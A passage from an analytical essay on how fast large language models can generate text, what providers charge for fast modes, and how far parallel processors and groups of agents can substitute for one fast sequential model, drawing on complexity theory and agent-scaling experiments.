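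Google has also tripled the on-chip memory of the TPU 8i, to 384 megabytes. All 1,024 chips together have 393 gigabytes, nearly enough to hold the weights of Llama 3 405B at one byte each. Google, however, mentions using this memory to hold key-value caches.

### How fast large and small models run

Of the two OpenAI models on Cerebras chips, the smaller generates more than 1,000 tokens per second and the larger up to 750, according to OpenAI. This is a rough comparison of model sizes, because each service may use a different number of wafers.

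OpenAI also guarantees a minimum speed to customers who pay for fast service. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists these guarantees, which apply 99 percent of the time:

| Model | Guaranteed tokens per second | Fast price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70 | $24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | $30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100 | $9 |

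Luna costs a seventeenth as much as Sol, but its guaranteed speed is only 25 percent higher. If price roughly followed size, Luna's top speed would be about four times Sol's under Epoch AI's square-root rule. The guaranteed speeds are minimums, so the actual difference may be larger. Judging by these guarantees, OpenAI seems to use the smaller size mainly to make Luna cheaper.

Anthropic's large models write at similar speeds in standard service. Edwards gives 68.2 tokens per second for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for the later Opus 5. In his lecture, Pope offers an explanation for why such speeds are common. Operators fill the memory with weights and key-value caches, because leaving it empty would waste money, and all of it is read once per token. A Rubin GPU can read its 288 gigabytes in 15 ms, and earlier generations took around 20 ms. These read times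 allow 50 to 67 tokens per second. The match could be a coincidence, since real services also use methods that Pope leaves out, such as speculative decoding.

### What providers charge for speed

Pope's lecture starts with the puzzle of why companies charge six times the price for about 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic did this with its first fast mode. At its launch on 7 February, output from Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million tokens at standard speed and $150 in fast mode (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* confirms the $150 price.

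By late 2026, the surcharge was much smaller, and both Anthropic and OpenAI charged twice the standard price for faster output. Anthropic's *Fast mode* still offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed, with the same model and no loss of quality. Opus 5.5 now costs $40 per million output tokens in fast mode, compared with the standard $20 listed in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 costs $80 in fast mode and $40 at standard speed. OpenAI charges $40 for GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the speed, compared with a standard price of $20 in *Codex pricing is not a single number*.

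Pope thinks fast service costs more mainly because fewer users share each batch. He also argues that a slower service could not be much cheaper than the standard one, because the arithmetic and the reading of each user's cache cost the same however long the user waits. Anthropic charges $12.50 per million output tokens for Opus 4.6 requests that can wait. This is half the standard price, a bigger saving than Pope's argument suggests, at least for customers.

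Neither company explains how it sets these prices. The fall from six times to twice the standard price in less than a year could reflect better hardware and software, more customers sharing each batch, or competition, so prices are a poor measure of the physical resources that speed requires.

### Speeds chosen for cost

Operators can get more total output from the same chips if they let users wait longer. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-less LLM Serving*, measured this with a 32-billion-parameter model on eight NVIDIA H20 chips. Services usually process long prompts in pieces, so that a new prompt doesn't delay the answers to other users. Compared with no limit on piece size, pieces of 512 tokens, the smallest tested, reduced total output by 15 percent for texts of about 8,000 tokens and by 60 percent for texts of about 64,000.

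The loss of output also depended on whether the model was serving programs or people. With more typical pieces of 8,192 tokens and the longer texts, output fell by 20 percent when programs sent one request after another, but by only 2 percent when requests arrived as they would from people. Lian and colleagues argue that operators should drop these limits for automated work, where nobody is watching the text appear. An operator who did so would be choosing slower individual answers on the same hardware.

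A model's commercial speed can be far below the physical limit. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second, up to 134 in fast mode and up to 750 on Cerebras chips, so the standard speed alone would be a poor guide to how fast a model of this size can run. Even 750 tokens per second may not be the limit, because OpenAI has to sell that service at a price customers will pay.

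A machine designed only for speed would be hard to justify commercially. Davies and colleagues calculate that 128 chips running Llama 3 405B produce more than 400 times as many tokens in total when serving 12,000 users as when serving one. A company that sells tokens has little reason to reserve so many chips for a single user, so the rarity of machines designed only for speed is not evidence that physics rules out faster ones.

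## Divided work: what loosely connected processors can and cannot do

Slow communication limits an AI system only on tasks that need many dependent steps, each using data from all over the machine. If the steps don't depend on each other, the parts of the machine rarely have to wait. If each step needs only a little data, one small, fast part can do all the steps.

Suppose a machine's parts are spread halfway round the Earth, so a signal takes 0.1 seconds to cross it. If a thousand copies of a model each spend an hour on their own attempt at a proof, signal travel adds 0.1 seconds to the hour. If a few copies write a report together and ask each other questions every ten minutes, they spend about 0.03 percent of their time waiting for answers. But if a simulation has a million steps and each step needs a sum of values from across the whole machine, signal travel alone takes 28 hours, compared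 with 1.5 seconds if the machine were in a 300 m building.

A large language model writing a single text is like the simulation, because computing each layer for each token requires adding up results from all the chips that share the model. Whether this limits the system's intelligence depends on how many hard tasks need one long chain of such steps, and how many a group of separate copies of the model could do instead.

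### Problems that resist division

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, problems that divide well are called efficiently parallel. A problem with input size n qualifies if a number of processors that grows as a fixed power of n can solve it in a time that grows only as a power of log n. For n = 1 million, (log₂ n)^2 is about 400, so the processors might need a few hundred rounds where a single processor needs a million steps.

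The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n. Most researchers believe that some of these problems have no efficient parallel solution, though nobody has proved it. The most likely examples are the P-complete problems, because if any of them had such a solution, every problem in P would. The standard P-complete problem is to compute the output of a circuit of logic gates. A processor can evaluate a gate only after the gates that feed it, and nobody knows a general way to avoid working through the gates in order.

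*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses bouncing balls as an example. A formula can predict where a single ball bouncing in a box will be at any later time. With five balls, each collision depends on the ones before it, so a computer has to work through them in order. Arrangements of many colliding balls can imitate any computer, so there is probably no general shortcut for predicting them.

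P-complete problems can still benefit from many processors. Rule 110 is a simple program that updates a row of black and white cells, where each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Predicting the result is P-complete. For a million cells and a million updates, one processor needs 10^12 steps, but a million processors need 10^6, because they can update a whole row at once. Each processor exchanges data only with its neighbours, so the machine can be as wide as the row without slowing down. A problem can therefore require a long chain of steps without the size of the machine adding to the time each step takes.

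The theory also leaves out the time signals take to travel. Fisher's bound implies that a very large physical machine cannot finish in a few hundred steps, even when a few hundred rounds are enough in theory.

It is hard to say how common inherently serial problems are in practice. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a survey by Tontici, who found at least one parallel algorithm for over half of the problems in a collection. The essay *hardware hedging* claims that most important scientific problems are highly serial and that deep learning is an exception, but gives no count. Like Rule 110, many scientific simulations must compute time steps serially but can update all locations within each step in parallel.

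### What a model can do in one pass

Most language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of an input together, one layer at a time. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model with 96 layers can read a text of 32,768 tokens in 96 steps, but writing it one token at a time takes more than 3 million steps.

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can work out in one pass. Earlier proofs showed that it can solve only problems in a class called TC^0. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input, if the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers can solve every problem in TC^0 if the input includes enough blank tokens. The blank tokens let the model do more work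 in parallel but don't give it more steps.

Keeping track of five cards through a long series of rearrangements probably lies outside TC^0, so no fixed number of layers is likely to be enough for every length. But the number of layers needed can grow slowly. A computer can combine the rearrangements in pairs, like the numbers in a long sum, so 1,000 rearrangements need ten rounds and a million need 20. If each round took two layers, the 126 layers of Llama 3 405B would be enough for 2^63 rearrangements, far more than any model could read. A chain of 1,000 steps that can't be combined in pairs is a more serious problem for 126 layers.

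A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a 126-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens runs 126,000 layers in sequence. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that transformers can solve every problem in P if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

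Merrill and Sabharwal examined a faster alternative to writing out steps, which is to repeat a block of layers. If the number of repeats grows as a power of the logarithm of the input length, transformers with enough blank tokens can solve exactly the problems that can be solved efficiently in parallel. For example, they can determine whether a route connects two points in a network. For an input of a million tokens, running all the layers of a 126-layer model 20 times means computing 2,520 layers in sequence, whereas writing a million tokens means computing 126 million. Developers could therefore add depth without such a long chain, but only for problems with an efficient parallel solution.

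### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues propose that progress on many important problems in reasoning, decision making and the prediction of physical systems requires more sequential steps as well as more parallel computation. They argue that several past advances fit this pattern, including deeper networks, chains of thought and game-playing programs that search many moves ahead. They call for faster processors with lower latency, citing Cerebras' wafers as an example. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which takes up the hypothesis, describes long serial calculations as close to the worst case for current hardware.

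They also proved a limit on diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine the whole output over many rounds. For text, this could avoid writing one token at a time. But if each round uses a network of fixed depth, and the output's complexity does not grow with the problem, even unlimited rounds solve only problems in TC^0. In one experiment they cite, a diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. The proof does not cover diffusion models whose output gets longer as the problem gets harder.

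The main weakness of the hypothesis is that the theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that the cases people meet in practice might have parallel solutions. Sandberg gives the example of finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. No known method is fast in every case, but engineers regularly use programs that solve such problems well enough for circuit design. Liu and colleagues also argue that school mathematics is inherently serial because a solution is a chain of arithmetic steps. This is true of problems of unlimited length, but most school problems need only a handful of steps, far fewer than a large model has layers.

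Often a less detailed answer is enough. We can predict a room's temperature without following every molecular collision, as we would have to do to predict the path of each molecule. When a task is too serial, Liu and colleagues recommend seeking a less detailed answer of this kind. They also accept that machine learning often succeeds by finding shortcuts, but reply that whatever remains after the shortcuts is serial by definition. This is correct, but it leaves open how much remains.

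Some calculations that look serial can be done in parallel. In *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which each state depends on the one before. Their method guesses all the states at once, checks in parallel whether each follows from the previous one, and corrects the guesses using a linear approximation of the system. A computer can combine the steps of a linear system in pairs, so the correction can also run in parallel. The method repeats the check and correction until the states are consistent.

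How many corrections the method needs depends on what happens to small errors. After t steps, an error has changed by a factor of about

e^(λt)

If λ is negative, small errors die out and the whole calculation takes time proportional to at most (log T)^2. If λ is positive, errors grow, by a factor of 22,000 in 100 steps when λ = 0.1, and the method converges too slowly to be useful. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) uses this work to dispute the common description of recurrent neural networks, which process their input one step at a time, as "inherently serial".

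The result does not help with the five balls, because collisions magnify small errors. It is unclear whether reasoning is more like the predictable systems or the chaotic ones. An early slip can ruin the rest of a calculation, while a badly chosen word in a summary may make no difference. Speculative decoding already does something similar, guessing ahead and checking the guesses in parallel, and it works best on predictable text.

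### One long attempt or many short ones

The simplest way to use many separate processors is to let each make its own attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and a program can recognize a correct answer, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 5 percent, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 99.4 percent of the time. But if a task has ten stages, each with a 5 percent chance of success, a complete attempt succeeds only about once in 10 trillion tries. If the program can check each stage separately, 100 attempts at each stage give a 94 percent chance of finishing the task, but the ten rounds have to run one after another.

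Without a checker, people often choose the answer that the most attempts give. This works only if attempts produce the correct answer more often than any other. If 30 percent of attempts give the correct answer and 40 percent give the same wrong one, adding attempts makes choosing the wrong answer more likely.

Several experiments compare voting with longer reasoning at an equal number of tokens. Liu and colleagues cite work by Aggarwal and Welleck in which longer reasoning beat voting across four sets of mathematics problems. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), the language model Qwen3-30B answered graduate-level science questions using 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. Improving one answer step by step scored 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points higher than voting on separate answers.

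Voting does even worse when a model has to carry out many steps in order. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compares reasoning before each step with voting on several immediate answers, using Google's Gemma3 models and the same total number of tokens for each method. Voting improved the results only slightly, far less than reasoning did.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite result for three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. With 16,000 tokens, separate attempts were about 22 percent more accurate than a single attempt extended by repeatedly telling the model to wait and think more. The models tended to overthink, so the extra steps could make their answers worse. Aggarwal and Welleck, by contrast, had trained their model to control the length of its reasoning. More steps in sequence evidently help only if the model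 can use them well.

The number of tokens is also an imperfect measure of the time and computation an attempt takes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. One attempt of 16,000 tokens needs eight times as many comparisons as eight attempts of 2,000 tokens combined. At 50 tokens per second, the long attempt takes 320 seconds, while the short ones take 40 seconds if they run side by side. Experiments that give both methods the same total number of tokens therefore give the long attempt more time and somewhat more computation.

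The best method probably depends on the type of task. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) argues that users cannot tell from earlier comparisons which method to choose in a particular field. It proposes testing methods in fields that differ in how much feedback the model gets and whether the model can undo its actions. A failed attempt at a proof wastes only computation, but an agent that deletes a file may not get a second attempt.

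### Groups of agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison of single agents with groups of agents. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and way of organizing the agents.

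In an independent group, agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralized group, a coordinator divided the work and reviewed the results. In a decentralized group, all the agents discussed the task with each other. A hybrid group had a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. Each group had at most four agents, which together got the same number of reasoning rounds as a single agent. The table gives average success rates.

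| Task | Single agent | Independent group | Centralized group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Groups of agents did best on financial analysis because its parts can be done at the same time. One agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third examined the effects on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. The coordinator split this short sequence among several agents, which then used much of their budget on messages and unnecessary checks.

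Decentralized groups did slightly better than single agents at finding information (35 percent) and at office tasks (66 percent), but reached only 33 percent in Minecraft. The average change over all tasks and types of group was −0.3 percent, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Small differences in the table mean little, especially for software and command-line tasks, where each combination had only 20 tasks.

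The Minecraft result shows that dividing a task badly hurts performance, but it does not set a limit on what groups can do. A coordinator that recognized the task as a short chain could have given all of it to one agent. The experiment also divided a fixed amount of work among more agents, whereas people often use groups to add computation, which could make up for some of the coordination overhead.

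The groups' losses arose mainly because agents had to write and read messages and knew only part of what the others had done. Kim and colleagues estimate that groups needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. Signal delay contributed almost nothing to the losses. At 50 tokens per second, an agent needs four seconds to write a 200-token message, while a signal needs 0.1 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth.

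From records of the agents' work, they estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, independent groups amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralized groups 4.4-fold. The groups' share of failed tasks, however, was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the team accounted for other factors, and independent groups did much better than single agents at financial analysis despite it.

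Kim and colleagues also found that groups of agents tend to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. In office tasks, however, decentralized groups did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 63 percent of the time. Their full statistical model explains 37 percent of the variation in results on combinations it was not fitted to, though it correctly predicts the best type of organization 87 percent of the time. As models improve, groups may become less useful for today's tasks, but people will also give them harder ones.

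A single agent can sometimes replace a group by switching between sets of instructions, called skills. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that this gives similar performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. But past a certain number of skills, the agent chooses the wrong ones more often, especially if they resemble each other. Arranging the skills in a hierarchy reduces the problem. Some division can therefore help even within one agent, much as modules do in a large brain.

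### Depth against width

Fewer, wider layers would shorten the chain of steps in both training and running a model, but this would help only if the model remained as capable.

The clearest experiment used small networks that learned to control simulated robots. Liu and colleagues report results by Wang and colleagues for a humanoid robot, the most complex of three tasks. A network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, even though the shallower network had about 128 times as many connections between its layers. The difference is so large because the number of connections grows with the square of the width.

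This is strong evidence that width can't always replace depth, but it comes from reinforcement learning with networks of only a few layers. Developers can't infer from it whether a language model with 60 wide layers would be worse than a model of the same size with 120 narrower layers.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, proved that depth and numerical precision largely determine which problems transformers can solve when their input is padded with blank tokens. Once layer width grows in proportion to log n, where n is the input length, widening the layers further doesn't let the transformer solve more problems. The result is about which problems a transformer can solve at any input length, so we can infer little from it about how well a trained model does on ordinary text.

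A model can also make up for missing layers by writing more. With half as many layers, it could write twice as many tokens and still go through the same number of layers in sequence. This would save no time on a long chain of steps, but the model could answer easy questions faster. It would also have to express more of its intermediate results in words.

### Can a cluster replace one fast mind?

A group of separate copies of a model could do much of what people want from advanced AI. Literature searches, trials of different designs and attempts at a proof all divide well, and the results for financial analysis show that even a small group can gain a lot. Checking a long argument divides better than writing one, because separate copies can check the steps at the same time, even if a person or model may have needed weeks to find them one after another.

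The agents' messages are also small. For Llama 3 405B, the key-value cache for a text of 64,000 tokens takes 15.75 gigabytes, but the text itself takes only about 250 kilobytes. One agent can send another its complete notes almost instantly without a fast connection, and the other can read all of them in parallel. Reading and using so much text is harder than sending it. Short summaries are easier to use, but they leave out details that may matter later.

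Agents can also act on outdated information. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that after ten interactions, agents' pictures of a shared environment overlapped by only 34 percent. Some delay is tolerable, since the copies in Google's training experiments could receive merged weights two updates late with no noticeable loss of quality. Agents that change the same file or database can tolerate less delay. They can check a shared record before each action, which takes 0.2 seconds even from the other side of the Earth. An agent writing 50 tokens per second produces only ten tokens in that time, so outdated information is usually caused by poor organization rather than distance.

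A cluster helps least when a task contains a long chain of steps that must be done in order. By Amdahl's law, if ten days of a 100-day project cannot be divided, no number of copies of a model can finish it in less than ten days. Only a faster model or a shorter chain would lower that limit.

By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a model 100 times as large generates tokens a tenth as fast, so it finishes a chain of steps sooner only if it needs less than a tenth as many tokens. The larger model may still be the better choice if the smaller one makes too many mistakes or can't do the work at all. A mixed system could use the large model for the hardest steps, the small one for routine steps, and many copies of both for search and checking.

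### Much larger or faster groups

Groups of four agents are a poor guide to groups of thousands. If every agent writes a 200-token report and reads everyone else's, each agent reads 600 tokens in a group of four and about 200,000 in a group of 1,000. A hierarchy in which each coordinator supervises ten others would reduce this to 2,000 tokens per coordinator, but information would pass through three levels of summaries before it reached the top. Kim and colleagues did not test whether such groups lose too much information, or whether better models would summarize well enough to prevent it.

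The experiments also used models at ordinary speeds and did not vary the delay between agents. Suppose agents halfway round the Earth from each other have to wait for a reply after every 1,000 tokens they write. At 50 tokens per second, they write for 20 seconds and then wait 0.2 seconds for signals to travel, so they spend 1 percent of their time waiting. If they wrote 1,000 times as fast, they would write for 0.02 seconds and still wait 0.2 seconds, so they would be idle 91 percent of the time. To keep the waiting at 1 percent, they would have to be within 20 km of each other or write 1,000 times as much between replies.
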